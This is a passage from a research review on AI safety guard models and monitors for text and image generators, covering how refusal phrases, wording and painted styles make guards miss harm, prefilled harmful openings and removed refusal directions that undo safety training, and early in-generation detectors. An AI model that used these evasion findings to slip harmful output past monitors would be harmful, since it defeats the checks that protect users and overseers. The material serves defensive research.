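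The effect varied widely across nine guard models. WildGuard reversed its verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers in response to at least one of three refusal phrases. It had initially caught only 67% of those answers, so the phrases made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. Neutral sentences used in place of the refusals reversed its verdict on only 0.7%. The reversal rates were 21.7% and 16.0% for the two versions of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and ranged from 6% to 18% for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Two guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, had reversal rates of only about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

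The likely reason is the training data. WildGuard's data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, none of them labelled "harmful". In GuardReasoner's data, 114 of 19,750 such refusals have that label. A guard that learned to treat every refusal as safe would almost always have been right in training. Aegis2's data includes 5,200 added safe answers of more varied kinds, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help, so its safe label covers a wider range of language. The comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their data. Training the same guard on both kinds of data would settle the question.

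Feng and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the guards. In seven of them, they found a small set of internal components that carried it, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, and switched these off. The average flip rate dropped from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unmodified answers hardly changed and the guards still recognised genuine refusals. With the shortcut gone, the guards still had some other basis for detecting the harm, which is evidence against the idea that an output filter can use only surface features.

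Evidence about single words comes mostly from prompts. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) searched guards' training data for the words most strongly associated with each label. In WildGuard's data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and words such as "What" and "How", because the synthetic safe prompts tended to be questions and the harmful ones commands. They then made meaningless strings out of words typical of harmful prompts. The more such words a string contained, the more often WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, flagged it. It isn't obvious how a guard should classify a meaningless string, but one that understood the text would have found no request in it.

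They also tried to subtract the effect of vocabulary. They shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning, scored the shuffled version, and deducted part of that score from the original one. When they did this in full for words associated with harm, WildGuard's precision across six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, and its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. So the vocabulary had been causing false alarms but also helping to catch real cases, because people who ask for something harmful do tend to use certain words.

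A low flip rate isn't enough to show that a guard understands what it reads, since a guard that passes everything never flips. A second kind of test keeps the alarming words and makes the content harmless. XSTest, a well-known collection, contains prompts such as how to "kill" a Python process, an example from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which reports that a guard far smaller than the usual ones does well on it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran many guards on a similar collection called PHTest, in which every prompt is harmless:

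| Guard model | Harmless prompts passed | Average F1 on six mixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 98.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 94.8% | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 87.9% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 80.2% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 27.9% | 70.1 |

The largest ShieldGemma raises the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts but misses much of the real harm. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, detects harm about as well as WildGuard and raises roughly half as many false alarms. A standard guard reads a text and predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", so it can do well in training by finding a few telltale fragments. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label. Its score is the difference, log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe), and every word contributes to it.

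Lek and colleagues also fed XSTest prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. The standard guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when one suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually. Like the other repairs, LLaDA-Guard changes how the guard processes text but not the stage at which it runs.

Dialect could be tested in the same way, but the available evidence concerns other kinds of model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, and found that they matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measured how often two chatbots refused requests on sensitive but legitimate topics. Refusals became more common when the user's profile stated that the user was Black, and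 they almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. That finding comes mainly from one of the two models, because the other hardly ever refused anyone. The researchers also inserted the dialect features artificially. Both studies make it plausible that guard models have similar weaknesses, but neither measured a guard model's verdicts.

### Photographs and paintings

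For images, the counterpart of a paraphrase is a change of style. The main evidence is already two years old and predates current image guards. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from a public gallery of AI-made pictures, and labeled them by hand. They then ran eight classifiers on them. Seven of these could detect sexual content, with the following F1 scores:

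| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter did worse on AI-made images, the kind it has to judge, than on real-world ones. But MultiHeaded and LLaVA did much better on AI-made images, and so did InstructBLIP when Qu and colleagues averaged over all kinds of harm. Training data explains part of the pattern. The developers of NudeNet and NSFW_Detector trained them only on real-world images, and those of MultiHeaded used only AI-made ones. Training data doesn't explain the result for LLaVA, a general-purpose model that reads both pictures and text. The real-world and AI-made sets also contain different pictures,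 so some of the gap may come from what the pictures show rather than how they look.

Qu and colleagues tested this more directly after noticing many artistic renderings and grids of small pictures among the AI-made images that the classifiers got wrong. They took 40 realistic photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant classifiers had identified correctly. They used an image model to turn each photograph into six increasingly strong oil-painting versions, and also arranged it into three grids of different sizes. After discarding photographs whose versions no longer showed the same content, they had 17 originals and 153 variants (102 paintings and 51 grids). NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and another classifier, Q16, were generally correct less often as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid larger.

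This result supports the surface claim for those three classifiers, but it is weak evidence for anything broader. The 153 variants aren't independent, because they all come from the same 17 photographs. The classifiers had identified every original correctly, so their accuracy could only fall. Repainting a photograph also removes detail. The experiment had no comparison in which the image model redrew the scene at the same strength as another photograph, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the painted style and how much from lost detail. More than half of the photographs failed the content check, which shows how hard it is to change only a picture's style.

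Here too, different training helped. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on their own images, including the AI-made ones. This version had an F1 score of 0.675 on a separate set of 800 AI-made images, compared with 0.577 for GPT-4V, the strongest of the original eight.

Newer studies provide limited evidence about style. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgments on 400 AI-made images. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with people on 59.0% of the images and a moderation API agreed on 89.2%, so the choice of filter matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't separate paintings from photographs. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, found that simple visual changes can reverse unsafe verdicts from all three commercial image services they tested, even when people can still recognise the content. *SafetyPairs*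 (2025) tests the opposite case with over 3,000 pairs of images in which an edit to a safety-relevant detail makes one image safe and the other unsafe. A good image guard would have to give different verdicts within each pair and keep its verdict when only the style changes.

### Whether a painted version is equally harmful

All the image results assume that a painting of a scene should be classified the same way as a photograph of it. Qu and colleagues call this an open question in a footnote, and they chose to judge images by content and intention, regardless of form. Someone who disagrees could conclude that the classifiers were right to be more lenient with the oil paintings. Many museums show nudes that a pornography filter would have to block if style made no difference.

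Policies differ on how to treat nude art. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image guard that follows written instructions, and one of its examples gives the guard two opposite rules, one that treats nude art as adult content and one that treats it as normal. The same verdict on a painting is then correct under one rule and wrong under the other. Disagreement about which images are unsafe is also common outside art. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four safety classifiers judged the same sets of generated images, and on one set the share they flagged ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, although all four agreed on which of the main sets were worse. The three people who labeled Qu and colleagues' images reached only moderate agreement, and Alecci and colleagues point to earlier work that found some of those images were mislabeled.

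How much style matters probably depends on the kind of harm. A working recipe for a poison is as dangerous in Shakespearean English as in plain English, provided the reader can follow it, so a filter that blocks only one version has made a mistake. A realistic fake photograph of a real person undressed can deceive people and humiliate its victim in ways that an obvious cartoon may not. With insults and hate speech, the tone is often part of the harm. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's pairs, the first sentence says that some people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions", and the second says that they "should go back to their own country". The larger Llama Guard scored the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.02. The researchers count this as inconsistency, but many readers would take the first sentence as a legal notice and the second as a slur.

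The case for sensitivity to wording or style is therefore strongest where nobody disputes that the content stayed the same, as with Feng and colleagues' harmful answers or the handwritten refusals, and weakest for artistic images, where the test depends on a contested policy.

### Why these tests can't show when harm was settled

Every experiment in this group starts from an existing text or image. The researchers rewrite it, add to it or repaint it, and then run a classifier on the result. They do not record how the original was made, and pictures from the web may not have been AI-generated at all.

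Two language models could write the same thousand harmful answers even if the harm was certain in one model as soon as it had processed the prompt, while every answer from the other could still have become a refusal until halfway through. A guard that takes only the text as input, tested before and after paraphrasing, will have the same flip rate for both models, so the flip rate can't show which model produced the answers.

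Lek and colleagues' experiment with partial prompts follows the guard's score over the course of a text and shows at which word the score jumps. The user had finished writing the prompt before the guard read any of it, so the experiment tracks the guard's reading rather than the writing of the prompt.

The flips also don't show that an earlier monitor would avoid the problem. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probe accuracy collapsed once the telltale words were gone. Detectors that read early denoising steps would need their own tests across styles.

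## When harm is settled in a language model's answer

If the request alone settled whether an answer was harmful, every model would give a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent, and classified 1,535 of the 41,944 answers (3.66%) as harmful.

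Those answers came from 509 prompts. The prompt alone didn't settle whether an answer was harmful, since only 18 of these prompts got a harmful answer from all seven models, and 159 got one from a single model. Each model answered each prompt once, so some of the variation may be due to chance in sampling. Training probably matters too, since all three Gemma models gave harmful answers to 43 prompts that none of the other four models answered harmfully.

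### What this means for prompt filters

Mishra and colleagues also compared their verdicts on the answers with the prompts' labels in their source datasets. The two agreed on only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because prompts labelled malicious received safe answers. This disagreement is weaker evidence against prompt filters than it appears, because about 84% of the malicious prompts come from two collections in which the label means prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions. Such a prompt need not ask for anything harmful, so a safe answer to it is unsurprising.

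The count of 18 in 509 doesn't depend on those labels, and it is better evidence against filtering prompts alone. A filter that ignores which model will answer has to block every prompt that might make any model fail. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma, so for most models such a filter would mainly block harmless exchanges.

Training on the models' actual answers helps only partly. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with answers and tested them on the prompts alone. For four of the five, slightly under half of the flagged exchanges were harmful. With the answers included, that share rose to between 58% and 64%. They didn't test a classifier trained only on prompts, which might do better. They also consider prompt filters useful for the most severe categories of harm, where an operator may accept many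 false alarms to avoid exposing any harmful text.

### How much the start of an answer reveals

The same classifiers then received the prompt with only the first part of each answer. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.04 here, and a perfect classifier would score 1. With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached 85–95% of their full-answer scores. The best one, a retrained Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with the whole answer. The other four made most of their gains within the first 10% of the answer.

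A likely reason is that the first words usually show whether the model is refusing or complying. Harm can therefore be detected early, but the experiment can't show that it is settled early, because Mishra and colleagues never had a model rewrite the rest of an answer from the 30% mark. A live monitor also can't identify the 30% mark, because the answer's final length is unknown while it is being generated.

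They list further limits. One language model supplied all the labels, including those in the test set. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, one human annotator marked 161 answers as harmful and the other marked 103. The prompts are all single questions, and the study includes no closed or frontier models. They also didn't run a complete monitor that stops answers, so they don't know how many safe answers it would cut off or how much harmful text would appear before it stopped an answer. Someone who knew about the monitor could also try to delay the harmful part of an answer.

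### Reading hidden states before the harm appears

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harm that isn't yet visible in the text. As the model writes, the monitor reads hidden states from one layer and computes three scores at each token:

- *f*, for signs that harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens
- *c*, for signs that the answer is safe or supportive, even if the subject is distressing
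- *r*, for how far the state has moved from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers, learned from safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts

The combined score is *g* = *f* − *αc* + *βr*, where *α* and *β* are fixed weights. The monitor smooths this score over time, weighting each new value 30% and the previous average 70%, and raises an alarm when the smoothed score crosses a threshold. The three scores use only 387 trained parameters.

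The training data for *f* contained explicit harm and labels marking where it began. The tests used subtler material. DiaSafety consists of conversations in which safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice includes bad advice that can sound reasonable. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how much each monitor slowed generation in a separate test on 63 prompts.

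| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 0.683 | 0.822 | 79.4% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.686 | 0.678 | 216.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.490 | 0.371 | 158.7% |

AERIC is clearly faster, because it reuses numbers the model computes anyway, while the others run a second model. Its lead in detection is less certain, since its 95% confidence intervals overlap those of Qwen3Guard-Stream on both datasets. More importantly, the detection scores come from the end of each completed answer, so they don't show that AERIC detects harm early. On Harmful Advice, the forecast *f* alone reached only 0.687 and adding *c* raised this to 0.843, so much of the monitor's strength there came from recognising safe answers.

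A second test did measure timing. Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests with instructions not to refuse. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the researchers had set AERIC's threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in a separate dataset, while the other guards kept their usual settings, so a more sensitive threshold could explain part of the difference. The test also counted every alarm, whether or not the answer was harmful.

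AERIC raised an alarm by the eighth token on 57.5% of the requests, which accounts for about nine in ten of all its alarms. Because so little of the answer existed by then, the monitor may mostly have been detecting harmful requests, which would still be useful but is different from forecasting harmful answers.

### Changing the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how far an answer's opening words determine the rest. They made base models, which have had no safety training, begin their answers to 330 harmful requests with a refusal. When the answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

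Qi and colleagues then measured how far safety training had shifted these models' next-token probabilities at each position in a harmful answer. The shift was much larger in the first few tokens than later. When they gave the safety-trained models the start of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

This is causal evidence that an answer's opening affects whether the rest is harmful, though a refusal opening came closer to settling the outcome than a harmful one did. After a refusal opening, even a model without safety training nearly always continued safely. A harmful opening greatly raised the risk of harm but did not make it certain.

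The effect of safety training also seems to be concentrated in the first tokens because of how developers trained the models. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training examples rarely write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Training also doesn't penalize a model that always opens with a refusal for what it would have written after a different opening. When Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the effect of safety training reached further into the answer, and the models often resisted common attacks better.

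Later work has extended this effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with its method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. The 2024 result is therefore better read as a finding about the models of that time than as a fixed property of language models.

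### Recognising harm and refusing

The opening words may in turn depend on the model's state before it writes anything. *HARC* (2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who compared hidden states at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference between them gave a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

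This direction may not represent harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found evidence that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different patterns in a model's hidden states. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. At that point, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model would accept resembled those for accepted harmless requests.

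To test whether the two patterns have different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern mostly left it at "No". They concluded that only the harmfulness pattern changes the model's judgment. A reader of their online summary pointed out that "No" also counted as the refusal reply in this test. The refusal pattern might favour words like "No", so an unchanged reply is weak evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same. The result for the harmfulness pattern doesn't have this problem.

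A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that reasoning models could tell harmful instructions from benign ones when asked, but often followed the harmful ones anyway. They complied less often when the prompt told them to make that judgment before responding, so recognising the harm had not settled whether they would comply.

*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores a prompt before the model answers it. The score is the average log-probability the model assigns to a set of refusing openings, minus the average for a set of agreeing ones. Across eight models, the average F1 on five datasets ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, about as good as dedicated guard models. The score can predict that a prompt is harmful, but it shouldn't be used to predict a harmful answer, because it is highest when the model is most inclined to refuse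 and its answer is most likely to be safe. A harmful request that the model is ready to answer gets a low score.

### Planned rhymes

Refusing or complying is a broad choice. Whether models also plan particular words in advance is a separate question. Researchers have mostly studied it with rhymes, because they know roughly where the rhyming word has to appear.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on couplets, including one whose first line ends in "grab it" (summarised in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers could suppress these features and insert those of another word. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model then ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about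 half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. In one test, he replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He thinks this limits where Anthropic's finding applies but doesn't refute it, since his models were far smaller and his tools differed.

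Where the intervention is applied also matters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering hidden states at the end of the first line worked across 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that most models keep relying on the rhyming word rather than the line break after it.

A plan can affect a model's output and still be open to change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, and the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, adopted it. When the researchers kept the words written under steering but switched the steering off before the last word, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words already written often hadn't committed them to the new one.

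Rhymes are also an unusual case. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming words in ordinary text. The probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies at eight tokens ahead, which was about the average distance to the rhyming word in the couplets. Planned rhymes show that a model can settle part of its output in advance when the form requires it, but they are weak evidence that it plans the details of a harmful answer in the same way.

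### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

A long chain of thought gives a monitor more time before the answer begins. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how early a probe could predict whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. The researchers used open models that had lost some of their safety training when developers taught them to reason. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and labelled each answer.

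On the StrongReject benchmark, a probe that read the hidden states after the full reasoning scored an F1 of 69 for one 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from the reasoning text, and guessing scored 27. The F1 measures how well a monitor identifies the safe answers, which were the minority. In the test of early prediction, the F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to be reliable.

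Chan and colleagues suggest that the outcome may be largely determined early, because probes trained on complete reasoning also worked on partial reasoning. The steady rise in the probe's score suggests otherwise. If the first few sentences had settled the answer and the probe could detect this, its score should have levelled off soon afterwards. The answer may have been settled early and become detectable only later, but the probe's scores can't show that. Chan and colleagues also warn that the link between hidden states and answers could be correlation without causation. A more direct test is to use their regenerated answers to count how often the verdict at each cut matches the final one.

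Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, followed a probe's score through the reasoning of seven open models. On average, the scores for safe and harmful answers began to separate around the point where the prompt ended and the reasoning began. When the probe combined hidden states from the prompt and the whole chain of thought, its best AUROC was 97.4%. When it read a single token, its AUROC averaged only 72.0%, and its score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. An early monitor that acts on one such reading would often be wrong.

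The reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The probes caught about 40% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. WildGuard labeled the answers, and refusal phrases often misled it in Feng and colleagues' tests, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

### Answers that change course

Models can also turn away from harm partway through generation. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) sorts the parts of a chain of thought into questions, such as whether the request violates safety policies, and harmful, safe and neutral statements. It examines what comes just before the first safe statement to find the best moment to remind a model of safety. Looking for one would be pointless if the first sentences always settled the answer.

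In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at later and later points in an answer, and read the model's hidden states there. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly those states separated harmful from harmless content. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The signal of harm can thus become clearer as the model writes, and a monitor that reads only the opening would miss this.

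The evidence that an outcome is settled early is therefore strongest for refusals. A model's state at the end of the prompt can determine whether it refuses, and once it begins a refusal, it nearly always completes it. For harmful answers, most of the evidence shows only that harm can be detected early, not that it is already settled. A harmful opening makes a harmful answer much more likely, but how much more depends on the model's training, and some models return to a safe answer. A firmer conclusion would require regenerating the answer many times from each of several points and reporting the share of harmful answers for each point.

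## When harm is settled in image generation, and detectors that read early steps

In image generators, as in language models, the prompt alone often doesn't settle whether the output will be harmful. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* reports an experiment with 7,640 prompts written on unsafe themes. Each prompt was used to generate ten pictures that differed only in their starting random noise. About 54% of the pictures were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. One suggestive prompt about two lovers produced a harmless close-up of hands from one starting noise and a picture labelled sexual from another.

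Many image generators use random numbers only for the starting noise, so the same prompt and noise always give the same picture. In that sense harm is settled before the first step, but this explains little about how pictures form. A more informative question is how early in generation changes to the prompt or the noise stop affecting the picture.

### Changing the prompt after one step

Wukong's developers switched prompts while Stable Diffusion was generating an image. They used "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" for the first denoising step and "A dog is on the grass" from the second step onwards. The finished picture still contained blood.

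This is causal evidence, since the developers changed the instructions and the unsafe element survived. But they show only one example, and they don't report how many prompts they tried, how often the blood remained, or whether a picture that began with the dog would have stayed harmless after a switch to the bloody prompt. Blood may also be an easy case, because a large red area is a coarse feature that the early steps are likely to settle. A fuller experiment would switch the prompt after each step in turn, for many prompts and starting noises, and report the share of pictures that stayed unsafe.

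### When the layout appears

In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) measured when image structure forms in three current generators. They wanted to know which steps to focus on when training a generator to follow complicated prompts, so their measurements don't concern harm directly.

Their method uses the fact that the finished picture can be estimated from a generator's calculation at any step. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a safety system from Alibaba, gives the formula. Let *x*₀ be the starting noise and *x*₁ the finished picture. At time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, the noisy picture is *x*ₜ = *t* *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) *x*₀. The generator predicts the direction *v* = *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the estimate of the finished picture is *x*ₜ + (1 − *t*) *v*.

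Suppose one value in the picture starts at −1 and should end at 3. A quarter of the way through, it is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0. The direction is 3 − (−1) = 4, so the guess for the final value is 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is correct. A real generator has to predict the direction without access to the finished picture. Its prediction is roughly an average over all the pictures that the current noise could still turn into, so early guesses are approximate.

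Yu and Lu used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well the guess at each step matched the prompt. The score rose steeply and then levelled off. They placed the end of the rise where the curve bent most sharply, which was after about 11% of denoising for SD3.5-Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev, or roughly steps 6, 7 and 11 of a 50-step run. By then the guesses showed the main objects and their arrangement.

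The percentages are approximate, partly because the sharpest bend in a curve depends on how the axes are scaled. CLIP also gives one coarse score for the whole picture, so a guess could match "a woman on a beach" equally well whether or not she is wearing anything. Yu and Lu also didn't change the prompt or add noise at the bend to see what would survive. Their result shows that a picture's layout is readable early, which makes early settling plausible but doesn't test it.

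A smaller experiment suggests that different features form at different times. Yu and Lu used FLUX.2-dev to make 64 pictures from each of ten difficult prompts. At steps 3, 7, 14 and 21, they compared the generator's internal activity between pictures that got a detail right and pictures that got it wrong. The differences for spatial relations were strongest at step 3 and then declined. The differences for the number of objects peaked at step 7, and the differences for attributes, such as an object's material, became widespread from step 7 onwards. Whether a figure is clothed seems closer to an attribute than to layout, so the harmful part of a picture might form later than its composition. This is a guess, because the prompts were about things like monkeys, cows and clocks.

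### Editing an existing picture

Many generators can also edit a picture that the user uploads. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies where these generators get their information. The generators divide a picture into small patches and compute attention scores, which determine how much each patch draws on the prompt, the uploaded picture and the other patches.

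When FLUX.1-dev generated a picture from text, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps. After that, the image patches drew mainly on one another. When the related model FLUX.1-Kontext edited a picture, its patches drew heavily on the uploaded image for most of the process, and mainly on one another only in the last few steps. An unsafe upload can therefore keep supplying unsafe content long after the layout has formed.

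Claims about the first few steps therefore apply less well to editing. If someone uploads a nude picture and asks the generator to add a necklace, the harmful content exists before generation begins, and a filter on uploads could catch it. But the generator keeps copying from the upload as it works, so removing the upload partway through might still change the result. The study doesn't cover harmless uploads that the user's instruction turns into something harmful.

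The attention scores are averages over ten prompts, and a high score doesn't prove that the information mattered. Yang, Li and colleagues provide some causal support by comparing the forming patches with stored examples of unsafe ones and restricting the flow of information through the patches that matched. This removed the unsafe content in 91% of cases when the generator worked from text and in 77% when it edited an uploaded picture. They conclude that the unsafe patches can be located early in both tasks, even though the uploaded picture continues to affect the patches during editing.

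### Detectors for unfinished pictures

High accuracy at an early step doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is reading the forming picture. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earlier in-generation detectors, a small network trained on the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts at step 5 of 50. The network correctly classified 91% of a test set that was half unsafe prompts and half harmless ones. Accuracy was 81% at step 15 and didn't return to 90% until step 50. A network that relied on the forming picture should have become more accurate at later steps, so this one may have been detecting the prompt's strong early influence rather than anything in the picture.

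The test set makes this more likely. The unsafe prompts came from I2P, a collection of prompts that people wrote on an image-generation site, and the harmless ones were captions of everyday photographs. A detector could do well on that test partly by telling user-written prompts from photo captions.

Wukong lets the generator run to step 10 and then reads one of the layers that match regions of the picture to words in the prompt. It gives that layer seven words for kinds of harm, such as "violence" and "sexual", instead of the user's words. The generator's weights determine which regions match each word, and a small trained network turns the matches into seven probabilities. Wukong stops generation if any of them exceeds 0.5.

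Wukong's developers compared it with seven filters that read only the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Wukong and two of these filters. The last three rows use prompts that other researchers had altered to get past text filters.

| Test set | Wukong at step 10 | OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong's own prompts | 0.955 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| I2P | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.713 |
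| CoPro | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.879 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.918 | 0.593 | 0.480 |

The correct answer in this test depended on the finished picture, which gives Wukong an advantage over prompt filters because they can't know which starting noise the generator will use. Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 after one step and peaked within the first ten.

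The developers also state that Wukong is about as accurate as filters on finished images, but they give no table to support this. They explain in an appendix that they left image filters out of the accuracy comparison because those filters need much more computation.

The labels still allow a rough comparison with a filter on the finished image, because they were produced in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini labelled each finished picture, with OpenAI's moderation model as a second opinion, and people checked about a tenth of the pictures. Wukong's classification at step 10 matched these labels 94.5% of the time on its own prompts, 85.8% on I2P and 92.3% on CoPro. Wukong therefore predicts a later filter's result well, but this kind of test can't show that it catches harm the later filter misses.

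The time saving is clearer. Wukong produces a result in about 1.9 seconds, while the Wukong paper reports more than 10 seconds for the usual process of finishing the picture and then checking it. The component times it lists add up to about 7.9 seconds for a finished 50-step picture, so the gap depends partly on how slow the image filter is.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built *FLOWGUARD*, a detector that works across generators. Most current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and expand it into pixels only at the end. FlowGuard replaces that slow expansion with a single linear formula, which produces a small, blurry preview. It then filters out fine-grained noise and passes the preview to an image classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on late steps first, then gradually on noisier ones. Adapting FlowGuard to a new generator only requires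 fitting a new linear formula, which needs no safety labels.

People labelled the test pictures after they were finished. At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators it had trained with and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four new ones. On two of the new ones, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. The other image classifiers in the comparison did far worse, and one flagged every picture. But those classifiers were built for finished pictures, and the researchers tested them on the same noisy previews as FlowGuard, so the result doesn't show how FlowGuard compares with an ordinary output filter.

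The FlowGuard detector's average F1 rose steadily from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to about 0.95 at the end, as one would expect if later images contain more evidence of harm.

### How CSTI reads the prompt's influence

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results for early detection. Its detector, CSTI, uses a calculation that many generators already perform. To make a picture follow the prompt more closely, these generators process the same noisy picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference between the two results.

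CSTI takes the hidden activations from one middle layer in both runs and subtracts them:

*D* = *H*(with prompt) − *H*(without prompt)

The layer has many channels, each of which holds one number for every position in the picture. CSTI summarises the differences in each channel by their mean and their root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference). If a channel's differences at four positions are 3, −3, 3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 3. If another channel's differences are all 0, its mean and root mean square are both 0. The means are the same, even though the prompt strongly affected the first channel and didn't affect the second. With only the means, CSTI caught 86% of unsafe inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. With only the root mean squares it caught 83%, and with both it caught 94.5%.

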